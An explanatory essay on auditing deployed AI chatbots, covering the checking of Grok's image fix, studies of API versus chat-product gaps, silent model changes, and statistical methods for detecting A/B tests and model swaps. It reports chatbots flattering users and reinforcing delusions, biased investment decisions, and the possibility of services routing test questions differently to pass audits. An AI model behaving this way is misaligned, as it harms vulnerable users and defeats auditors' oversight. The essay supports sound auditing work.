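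X and xAI did not answer detailed questions, including one about what they had changed between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" without identifying any errors in the tests.

### Checking that a fix reaches everyone

On January 15, the British media regulator Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept open the investigation it had begun three days earlier to find out what had gone wrong and what X was doing about it. The European Commission said it would "carefully assess these changes" and opened its own investigation on January 26. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement. The Reuters results suggest that Ofcom and the Commission were right to wait.

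A regulator would first need a list of the products that share the feature. Vergnolle found that X and xAI offer three variants of Grok, and that none of X's three annual risk reports to the Commission mentioned or assessed Grok. The regulator would then have to check each variant on accounts with and without a subscription in every country it is responsible for. Across the 27 EU countries, that makes 162 combinations. A fix might also miss 2% of users in any combination, for instance if its rollout stopped at 98%. Finding a gap that small takes 149 accounts, as with Anthropic's pricing test, so checking every combination would take about 24,000 accounts.

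A regulator is unlikely to be able to do this by testing alone. It would also need company records showing when each change reached all accounts in each variant and which accounts the company excluded, if any. It should check that its test accounts did not get special settings. Tests are still useful because records can be wrong too, and a second round some weeks later can show whether the fix has lasted.

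Ofcom has used both methods. It sent X formal requests for information, which companies must answer accurately, completely and on time or face fines. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced on February 17 that its researchers would test X and Grok on X during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Announcing a test in advance gives a company time to improve its behavior, though there is no evidence that X did so. Ofcom had already determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so the standalone Grok app appears to remain unexamined.

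The investigation did uncover a fault that affected only some accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, reports that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. This happened only "under specific conditions" and was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. X then changed its system so that it hides such material consistently. Ofcom did not publish the conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule, a bug or an experiment caused X to treat these accounts differently.

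Ofcom is now concentrating on whether X met its duties on illegal content, and its October update does not report the results of its spring tests. The Commission had not reached a decision either when Vergnolle wrote on December 3. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that because the Commission has opened formal proceedings, national regulators in the EU can't take action over the same suspected breaches. The Commission therefore has to establish for all 27 countries whether X's fix works.

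Ofcom has since announced regular research on social media and video services, using fictional accounts for users aged 13 to 17 (*Transparency notice*, June 2026). Repeated tests can catch a safeguard that works on the day it is announced but later stops working.

### What reporters should record

Reuters recorded much more than most people who post a screenshot, and its dates and counts made it possible to weigh the results. A few more details would have settled several of the questions above. A reporter testing an AI product should write down:

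- **Account type.** This includes the subscription, the stated age, whether the company has verified it, and whether the account is new. After January 9, nobody could interpret a blocked request on X without knowing whether the user had paid.
- **Place.** The country alone is not enough if the tester used a VPN, since the product may have detected a different location.
- **Time.** The hour and time zone matter on the day of a fix. The date should also stay with the finding when others repeat it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned the Reuters result in October without saying when the tests took place, and a reader could easily have taken it for a new one.
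- **App version.** For Grok, the reporter should note whether the request went to the public account, the chatbot inside X or the standalone app, along with the version number.
- **Number of attempts.** The count should cover every prompt from every account, with refusals, errors and silence listed separately. Nine rows, one for each Reuters reporter, would have shown whether one account kept refusing while the others complied.

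The reporter should also keep a log that others can check, with the exact prompts and complete answers. For a search summary, the log should include the saved page and a screen recording, since the page code may contain text that Google never displayed. A Grok log is harder to share, because publishing it would spread the images the story is about. Reuters limited the harm by using photos of its own reporters and not asking for nudity. A public version of the log can replace each image with a short description, while an editor keeps the originals if the law allows it.

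Before publication, the reporter can send the company the account names and test times and ask whether any of the accounts were in an experiment. Only the company can look this up. If it declines to answer, the reporter can report that alongside the results.

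## Studies that compare what researchers test with what users get

Reuters tested Grok in the apps people use. Academic researchers more often query models through the API, which is faster and cheaper, and then describe the results as the behavior of ChatGPT or Claude. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared API results with answers from real users' accounts, from the chat products, or from the same API months later, and all found substantial differences. None of the studies could identify which arm of an A/B test an answer came from, so bucketing is only one of several possible causes.

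### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants logged in to their own accounts, asked the chatbot 13 questions, each in a new chat, and pasted the answers into a survey. Nine questions were requests for five suggestions, such as restaurants, credit cards or companies the user might like. The other four came from standard tests of academic knowledge and moral judgment. The researchers also put the questions repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, without any information about the user.

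The models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Answers in users' accounts varied more on all nine of these questions, by each of three measures. On one medical question, the users' chatbots between them chose all four possible answers, while the API models did not. But the researchers chose these exam questions because the API answers to them already varied, so this result doesn't show how often users get wrong answers to ordinary exam questions.

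The obvious explanation is personalization, and the researchers tested it with simulated users. Through the API, they placed a stranger's earlier conversation or a short invented profile before each question. The profiles tended to produce even more variety than the real accounts. A larger test used 514 exam questions and compared answers given to ten simulated users, each with a chat history, to answers from ten tries without one. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user an answer it never gave in the ten tries without a history. Some of that is sampling noise, since ten more tries without a history would also have produced a few new answers.

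So personal context can produce this much variety, but that doesn't prove it did so in the 800 accounts. ChatGPT's system prompt and settings also differed from the API's, and the participants lived in different places. The survey probably made personalization stronger than usual, because its instructions told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions before they began.

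Another reason for caution is that half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account. The researchers also checked a sample of 50 links to participants' chats and found only 32 usable. Four of those contained earlier conversation, although the instructions asked for a new chat each time.

The journal version, *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), calls for companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic user profiles. These profiles would make simulated users more realistic but would not reveal which A/B test arm any user was in.

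### The gap between the API and the chat product

Jennifer Wang and colleagues, who divided the path from question to answer into nine layers, compared answers from the API and the chat product between March and May 2026, removing personal history as far as they could. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and ran every question five times through each route. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the chat product, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points.

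The gap was largest on a test of sycophancy. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs each post with a version rewritten so that the poster is in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the poster in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API but 44.2% in the chat product. Five of the other six systems also did worse in the chat product, by 8 to 19 points. Testing through the API would therefore have underestimated sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI missed in GPT-4o, in six of the seven systems.

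Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o itself. They sent 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic episodes, pseudoscience and similar subjects to GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT, which produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, and research assistants copied the messages to and from ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviors, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four positive ones, such as referring the user to outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

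GPT-4o's negative score averaged 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. Its score for referring users to help was about 40 times as high in ChatGPT as through the API. GPT-5's negative scores were 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in ChatGPT, a difference well within the margin of error. Researchers therefore can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the gap depend on the model and the behavior.

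There were only 14 conversations in each setting, and the graders often disagreed. The correlation between the two assistants' scores was 0.41 over all eight behaviors, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It was 0.68 for referrals to help, which makes that finding fairly solid, but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so those scores are nearly useless. The main results still held whichever assistant's grades the researchers used, and also when GPT-5 did the grading. Early in the conversations, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes more through the API, but by the last five turns the two routes gave similar results.

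Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI routes emotional messages in ChatGPT to other models, while Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign of this in the API. Their results fit this explanation. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's positive score exceeded its negative score in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies, which probably sounded less like distress. After one reassuring conversation, a research assistant noted that GPT-4o "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". This explanation is still a guess because the paper gives no dates for the chat conversations.

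### Rankings that change with the route

People often use benchmarks to choose between products, so a gap between API and chat scores matters less if it is the same for every product. Jennifer Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by chat score. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52 across benchmarks.

The correlation varied widely around that average. On two benchmarks it was 0.96, so the API ranking was nearly right. On a set of school math problems it was 0.07, but all seven systems had scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, and a ranking based on such small differences means little.

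Reversals between products from the same company are more worrying. On the questions about social stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 1.3 points higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points lower in ChatGPT. A school that relied on API scores to choose the less prejudiced model for use in ChatGPT would have chosen the wrong one.

The paper also says that switching from the API to the chat product can lower accuracy as much as going back a full model version. This comparison is misleading because the newer model tested, GPT 5.4 run without reasoning, scored lower than GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks. The size of the difference is real, but going back a version would have raised most of the scores.

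### Why copied system prompts did not close the gap

The system prompt is a plausible cause of the differences between ChatGPT and the API, because ChatGPT adds one and a plain API request has none. After controlling for wording, memory and timing, the researchers added publicly circulating copies of the system prompt to the API requests for five of the systems.

The copied prompts made the API answers less consistent from run to run, bringing their consistency close to that of the chat products. They did not close the accuracy gap, which averaged 6.5 points without the copied prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging the paper's detailed results gives lower figures, 3.8 and 4.2, but supports the same conclusion. In those results, the copied prompt narrowed the gap in 28 of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark and widened it in 17. The table shows how much the effect varied.

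| System and test | API | API with copied prompt | Chat product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, pronoun puzzles | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, pronoun puzzles | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, choosing how a story continues | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

The prompt seems to account for the whole gap in the first row but accounts for very little of it in the second. In the last two rows, it moved the API score away from the chat score. The copies of the prompt may have been incomplete or out of date. Even a perfect copy would reproduce only one layer of the deployed system, and a model may respond differently to the same instructions if the provider has also changed its weights or settings.

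The researchers also varied the randomness of four models' output, which made no significant difference to accuracy on the two benchmarks they tried. Changing how long the models reasoned made a significant difference in only one of eight cases. The remaining possible causes are in the layers that outsiders can't see or set.

### Three accounts and one strange result

Jennifer Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of three accounts per provider can't rule out A/B tests. The individual scores on the stereotype questions also leave some doubt about ChatGPT, whose three accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The accounts on each Claude and Gemini system scored within about a point of one another.

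The researchers did not count the differences between the three ChatGPT accounts as significant, because by their test differences this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But the second account trailed the others by about as much as the chat products trailed the API on average. The test also did not account for all three accounts answering the same questions. Comparing them question by question would have been more sensitive, and the second account warranted further checking.

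Two other checks in the paper's appendix are more reassuring. The hour and the day of the week explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about whether the main tests used a new chat for every question, but this seems to matter little. When the researchers repeated the stereotype questions with a new chat each time, Claude Haiku's accuracy changed by about one point and ChatGPT's by 0.2 points.

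GPT 5.4 Thinking's 19-point gap on the pronoun puzzles is harder to explain. It was far larger than any other gap on the six general tests, and judging by the standard error in the paper, it varied between the five runs with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the answers to the 133 puzzles had varied independently, at the rate of change between runs that the paper reports, the standard deviation should have been only about 3 points.

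So something probably affected whole runs at once. The runs came from several accounts, so one account in a worse test arm could produce this pattern, but so could a temporary switch to a smaller model or a fault in the automated browser. Of all the results in the four studies, this one looks most like bucketing. The paper doesn't show which account produced which run, and a breakdown by account would be an easy way to start checking.

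### How audit results expire

Even a test of the right product may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with those of SpiralBench, a benchmark that used the same opening messages. Its creator had tested the same models in August. GPT-4o had barely changed between the two tests. GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, but by October the proportions had reversed. GPT-5 itself graded both sets of replies, so these figures don't depend on the research assistants.

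The paper concludes that behavior can change this much while the "version" stays the same. That goes too far, because OpenAI says the identifier the paper used points to whatever GPT-5 model ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Instant, announced on October 3, may well explain the reversal. Still, anyone who cited the August result in October under the same name would have been badly wrong.

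A change under a dated identifier is more surprising, since the date suggests a fixed version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models from five providers to act as venture capitalists and decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 API calls in all. Each run of one model on one pitch used 216 founder profiles, 25 times each.

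Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way a year later, and it had changed. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used.

| Behavior of gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra money for founders from elite universities | €16,950 | €12,966 |
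| Advantage of French names over White American ones, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Disadvantage of a Chinese university compared with an American one, in standard deviations | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If all nine measured effects are considered together, a change this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. No single effect passed Facchini's strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the independent units. So there is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but much less evidence about which effects changed. Five weeks later, in October 2026, the same model gave results that Facchini could not distinguish from September's.

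The prompts in the two September rounds were identical character for character, so Facchini's wording can't be the cause. The records from 2025 are weaker because they don't include the name of the model that answered, and Facchini had to rely on the program used at the time to establish which model it had requested. The answers alone also can't show whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it ran the same model.

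Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. Its preference for elite founders, measured in euros, nearly doubled between September and October 2026, while the model identifier stayed the same. The share of answers that proposed investing exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Facchini repeated the test only once and can't say whether the change lasted. During the October run, the last four-fifths of the requests went through about ten times as fast as the first fifth, which suggests that Anthropic may have handled them differently.

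Some of the 2025 audit's findings still held for the newer models. In all 16 runs of the baseline pitch, across models from all five providers, founders from elite universities got more money on average. An auditor could therefore have safely predicted that the next year's models would favor these founders, but not by how much or in what way. DeepSeek's 2025 model invested in them 7 percentage points more often than in other founders and, when it invested, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor invested in them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts both times would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

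This is a practical problem for regulators. New York City requires employers who use AI hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and accepts the result for up to a year. Facchini's test concerned investment, not hiring, but employers also build tools on models they don't control. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. An employer with an audit of the older model could have kept using the same model name and audit certificate while its requests went to a different model.

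Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider changes the model instead of at fixed intervals. That makes sense for announced changes, but nobody announced one that would explain the results for gpt-4.1. Regular retests would still be needed to catch unannounced changes.

### How much of this could be bucketing

The designs exclude different causes, and every comparison leaves at least two that its authors could not separate.

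| Comparison | What the design excludes or shows | Causes it cannot separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 users' accounts and the API | Personal context alone can produce this much variety | Personal history, product layers, location, bucketing |
| 56 long conversations, by API and in ChatGPT | New accounts and temporary chats exclude personal history | Product layers, including routing to other models, and bucketing |
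| Nine benchmarks, by API and in the chat products | Memory was off and requests were simultaneous, so history and time matter little | Product layers and bucketing |
| GPT-5 through the API, August and October 2025 | There was no chat product or personal history, and GPT-4o hardly changed | A change over time and bucketing |
| GPT-4.1 through the API, a year apart | The prompts were identical, with no chat product or personal history | A change over time and bucketing |

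Bucketing probably doesn't explain the average gap between the API and the chat products. All seven systems did worse in the chat product, so the test accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all have had to be assigned to experiment arms that lowered accuracy. Product layers that every user gets are a simpler explanation. Bucketing is a more plausible explanation for individual outliers, such as the results on the pronoun puzzles.

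The survey of 800 users had by far the best chance of reaching a small arm. If OpenAI had been testing a change on 2% of ChatGPT's users, about eight of the 400 ChatGPT participants would have had it, and the chance of missing it altogether would have been about 0.03%. But each participant asked each question only once, and participants had different histories, so no one could have told from the data that eight unusual answers came from the same arm.

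If Facchini used one account per provider, and the provider assigned arms by customer, all 5,400 calls in a run came from the same arm. In that case, the study could not show whether OpenAI changed gpt-4.1 for everyone during the year or only for the group of customers that included Facchini. A second customer running the same prompts on the same days could have helped distinguish the two.

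## How auditors can separate bucketing from chance

None of the four chatbot studies could tell which arm of an A/B test an answer came from, but an older study of shopping websites could. Using only the pages customers see, *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) traced puzzling hotel results on Expedia and Hotels.com to A/B tests. An auditor can adapt its design to a chatbot, although a chatbot's answers vary much more by chance than a list of hotels does.

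### Twin browsers on Expedia

Hannak and colleagues tested whether shopping sites change prices, or the order of search results, depending on who is searching. Two people can also get different results for other reasons, for instance because a hotel has just sold out or because a site's data centers are briefly out of sync. Every experiment therefore included two browsers or accounts with identical settings that ran the same search at the same moment. The researchers treated any difference between these two as noise, and counted other differences as personalization only if they exceeded that level.

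They began by paying 300 people $1 each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A hundred searched general retailers, a hundred searched for hotels and a hundred for rental cars. Each time a participant searched, the researchers' server repeated the search twice from browsers without cookies. The study covered 16 sites, with 20 searches on each, and found personalization on nine. Some participants saw prices hundreds of dollars higher than those in the cookie-free searches. On Expedia and Hotels.com, however, the two cookie-free searches rarely matched each other, so the researchers could not draw conclusions about personalization there.

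They then ran their own browsers, which kept their cookies and repeated the same searches every day. Each browser differed in one feature, such as its type or operating system. On some travel sites they also opened six accounts. They left two idle as twins and used the other four to click on or reserve the cheapest or most expensive option every night for a week. On Priceline, the accounts used to choose cheap hotels began to get results in a very different order.

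On Expedia, two identically configured browsers posing as Chrome got different hotels. The first got the same hotels as a browser posing as Internet Explorer, and the second got the same hotels as one posing as Firefox. These matches lasted for days. The researchers sorted 12 setups by matching results into groups of six, five and one, and suspected that these were three arms of a test. Someone who had compared only the first Chrome browser with the Firefox one would have wrongly reported that Expedia treated Firefox users differently.

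To check, the researchers had one browser delete its cookies after every request. If Expedia assigned arms by cookie, this browser should have moved between arms at random, and it did. Its results matched the largest arm 62% of the time, the other two 21% and 9% of the time, and none of them 7% of the time. Two Expedia executives later confirmed by phone that the company ran extensive A/B tests on both sites.

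The paper says the tests steered "a subset of users" toward more expensive hotels. Going by the cookie experiment, that subset was more than 80% of new visitors, because the two largest arms had expensive hotels near the top. It may be more accurate to say that a small arm got cheaper hotels.

### Ten accounts and 250 answers

Hannak and colleagues at first treated A/B tests as just another source of noise. An auditor looking for A/B tests has to separate their effects from sampling noise, and one pair of twin accounts isn't enough to do that. If the company splits its users evenly between two arms, both twins will be in the same arm half the time. Even when they are in different arms, a single pair of differing answers could be due to chance.

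The solution is to use more accounts and to repeat the prompt on each of them. Suppose an auditor has *k* accounts with the same plan, country and settings, and sends the same question about ibuprofen *r* times from each. Every repeat starts a new chat with memory off, and all the accounts run at the same time. An answer fails if it leaves out the maximum daily dose. In this invented example, the chatbot's old version fails 20% of the time and its new version 60%, and the provider is testing them half-and-half. With *k* = 10 and *r* = 25, the failures might look like this:

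| Failures out of 25 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment by user | 4 | 16 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 15 | 100 |
| Assignment by request | 9 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 13 | 100 |

Both rows have the same total, so an auditor who pooled all 250 answers would report a 40% failure rate either way. The rows differ in how the failures are spread over the accounts.

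To measure it, the auditor first calculates how much answers vary within an account, counting a failure as 1 and a good answer as 0. In the top row, this variance averages 0.20. If chance alone made accounts differ, their failure rates would have a variance of about 0.20 / 25, or 0.008. The actual variance of the ten rates is 0.054, 6.8 times as large. In the bottom row, the variance expected from chance is 0.0096 and the actual variance is 0.0107, only 1.1 times as large.

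A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce ratios this large. The auditor shuffles the 250 answers, assigns 25 to each account and recalculates the ratio, repeating this many times. A ratio of at least 6.8 would appear in fewer than one in a million shuffles, and a ratio of at least 1.1 in about 35% of them.

Let *p* again be the share of users in the new arm, *d* the difference between the two failure rates, and *v* the average variance within an account. With assignment by user, the ratio should come out at roughly

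1 + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*² / *v*

which is 6 in this example. If the versions failed 35% and 45% of the time instead, it would be about 1.3, and the auditor could easily miss the split. Raising *r* to 400 would bring the ratio back above 5. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours so as not to trip the chat products' defenses. At that pace, 400 repeats would take one account eight hours. Repeats are the remedy when the versions differ only slightly. When the new arm is small, the auditor needs more accounts.

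### What the failure counts leave open

The results in the bottom row look exactly like those of a single-version chatbot that fails 40% of the time. No amount of yes-or-no scoring can distinguish the two, because drawing a version at random and then an answer gives the same results as a single 40% chance of failure.

Recording other features of each answer, such as its length, can help auditors detect assignment by request. If the new version also writes shorter replies, every account will get both short and long answers, and most failures will be among the short ones. The 40-line limit in Anthropic's plan mode test would have produced this pattern if Anthropic had assigned it by request. To detect assignment by session, auditors can repeat a prompt several times in each session and check whether the answers resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the same account's other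 sessions.

A high ratio shows that accounts differ but not why. In the top row, the accounts fall into two clumps, with 2 to 7 failures and 12 to 18. Personal histories would more likely have produced a smooth spread. The auditor can repeat the test a week later and see whether the same accounts fall into the same clumps. Expedia kept browsers in the same test arms for nearly three weeks but reshuffled them around April 21, so a retest should not wait too long.

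Auditors need a different score for free text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how similar every pair of answers is. They compare pairs within one set of answers with pairs drawn from two sets, and use shuffling to judge the difference. They designed the test to measure the effect of changing a prompt, but an auditor could put one account's answers in each set. The test can find only differences that affect the similarity score. A missing sentence about the maximum dose might hardly change that score, so counting failures is better when the danger is already known.

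### Model Equality Testing

Developers who rent access to a model have a related problem, because the company running it may have altered it or substituted a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only the answers:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy, with the same settings, and collects a set of answers from each.
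2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The tester adds the average count within each set, then subtracts twice the average count for pairs that straddle the two sets. This is the distance between them.
4. The tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times, recalculating the distance. If the real distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources differ.

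If pairs within each set share 30 characters on average and pairs across the sets share 22, the distance is 30 + 30 − 44, or 16. The distance would be about zero for two identical sources.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing. A completely different model was easier to detect. The test always caught the swap unless both models belonged to Meta's Llama family, and for some Llama pairs it caught the swap about 75% of the time.

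In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies audited and passed on all its endpoints. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication. The findings are more than two years old and can't be used to judge the same companies today.

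*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three unofficial resellers of AI models. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed measurably from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, since the test covers only the answers sampled.

### Cheaper tests for changed models

Model Equality Testing is too expensive to run every hour, and later researchers have mostly tried to make such tests cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and a shift in the average probabilities shows that something about the model or the servers has changed. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for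 Model Equality Testing.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method works only where the API returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

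In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They search for short prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely replies. With randomness at its lowest setting, the unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same reply. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, a redirect from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

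The newest test comes close to what an auditor of A/B tests needs. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied relays, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. They asked models to choose from lists of options such as numbers, letters or colors. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern can be used to identify it. Five questions, asked 50 times each, reliably detected a swap between any two of 16 current models, for less than five cents per audit in the cases they priced.

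They can also estimate what share of requests a relay diverts to another model. If the advertised model picks "7" 60% of the time, the substitute picks it 20% of the time, and the relay's answers contain it 50% of the time, the relay has diverted a quarter of the requests. In simulations with half the requests diverted, the typical error was about 6 percentage points after 250 requests and under 2 points after 2,500. The researchers have not yet tried this method on a live service that mixes models. The method would fail if the relay detected the test questions and sent them to the advertised model.

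A hidden system prompt can change the fingerprint even when the model is the same. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, the test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 as unchanged at least 69% of the time, but it often rejected the three other models. These rejections are false alarms for a relay's customer but useful to an auditor looking for A/B tests, because two arms may differ only in their system prompts.

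### Testing without a reference copy

Gao and colleagues could run a trusted copy of Llama because Meta publishes the weights, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for ChatGPT. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses building a substitute by extracting a chatbot's system prompt and giving it to a publicly available model. This is faster and probably cheaper than testing the real chatbot by hand, but the copy may behave differently, especially if the auditor doesn't know the exact prompt or underlying model. Wang and colleagues tried a similar approach with copied system prompts but could not reproduce the chat products' accuracy. The plain API is no better as a reference, because a sensitive test would flag every account as different from it, including accounts outside any experiment.

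An auditor could instead use accounts as references for one another, asking the 250 fingerprint questions from each of 20 accounts and testing whether all the answers came from the same source. It is best to start with a single test of all the accounts together, because testing each of the 190 pairs at a 5% false alarm rate would flag nine or ten pairs even if every account had the same version. Neither of Chauvin's methods would work here, because chat products don't normally show token probabilities or let users set the randomness.

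Such a test can show that two accounts have different versions, but not which version is normal or which model produces either one. Repeating the test for several weeks gives clues about the cause of the difference.

| What the accounts do over several weeks | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| They form two stable groups | An A/B test by user, or a rule the auditor has overlooked |
| One group grows until it includes every account | A staged rollout |
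| They all change on the same day | A change for everyone |
| Each differs from all the others | Personalization |
| Each gives two distinct kinds of answer | Assignment or routing by request |

Once an auditor has sorted the accounts into groups by fingerprint, such as the model's favorite color, they can put the slower questions about drug doses or self-harm to only a few accounts from each group. These questions are still needed because versions with different fingerprints may be equally safe. Accounts with the same fingerprint may also differ in safety, since an experiment on a safety filter would probably not change the favorite color. The auditor should therefore put some of the dangerous questions to every account.

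### AI agents as test users

Opening and running hundreds of accounts by hand is tedious, and simple scripts don't behave much like people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents instead. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 invented personas based on census and political survey data. GPT-4o read every post in the account's feed and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

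Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty had matching profiles, and the other 60 were split into three groups of 20, each with one change that X could detect or guess: age, gender or location. The agents' instructions stayed the same, so a systematic difference between groups had to come from X's response to that change. These changes made little difference on average across personas, but they sometimes mattered for individual personas. X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed.

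Twenty accounts with the same persona and profile amount to a twin design with 20 twins. The study was big enough to find an A/B test, though it was not looking for one. If X had been testing a change on 2% of accounts, about 22 of the 1,120 would probably have had it. Recognizing them would have been harder, because once X shows two identical agents different posts, they react differently, X learns different things about them, and their feeds diverge even if both are in the same arm. An auditor of a chatbot with memory would have the same problem, and should ask the fingerprint questions first, while the accounts are still identical, and again later in chats that don't use memory.

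Agents could also build up the months of ordinary use that a researcher's new account lacks. An agent that asks about homework every afternoon and gossips in the evening might test ChatGPT's age prediction better than an adult typing during office hours. The agent would still be imitating a teenager, so auditors would need to compare its account with those of real teenagers to see whether the system treats them alike.

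The cost depends largely on subscriptions. The 149 accounts needed to find an arm with 2% of users would cost about $3,000 a month on a $20 plan, not counting any payment for the agents. Auditors can avoid the subscription expense by using free accounts, but then they can't detect tests on paying customers.

Platforms also try to remove fake accounts. Morosini and colleagues spread out the registrations, added human-like pauses and gave each account an IP address in the right location, but X still temporarily locked some of the accounts. Spammers use the same tricks, so a company that catches such accounts can't easily tell that they belong to researchers. The agents wrote no posts, which limited their effect on other users.

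The researchers consulted a law clinic and cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US court decision, as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms of service. That case concerned criminal liability under the federal anti-hacking law. It doesn't prevent a company from closing researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

### Volunteers and donated logs

Auditors can also collect data from real users, who already have the characteristics that agents imitate. In *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), shoppers installed a browser extension that let them point researchers to suspicious products and helped collect the prices. The three-month trial found price differences on well-known sites and on obscure ones that the researchers might never have thought to check. Stanford researchers similarly collected chatbot answers from 800 people, who pasted them into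 a survey.

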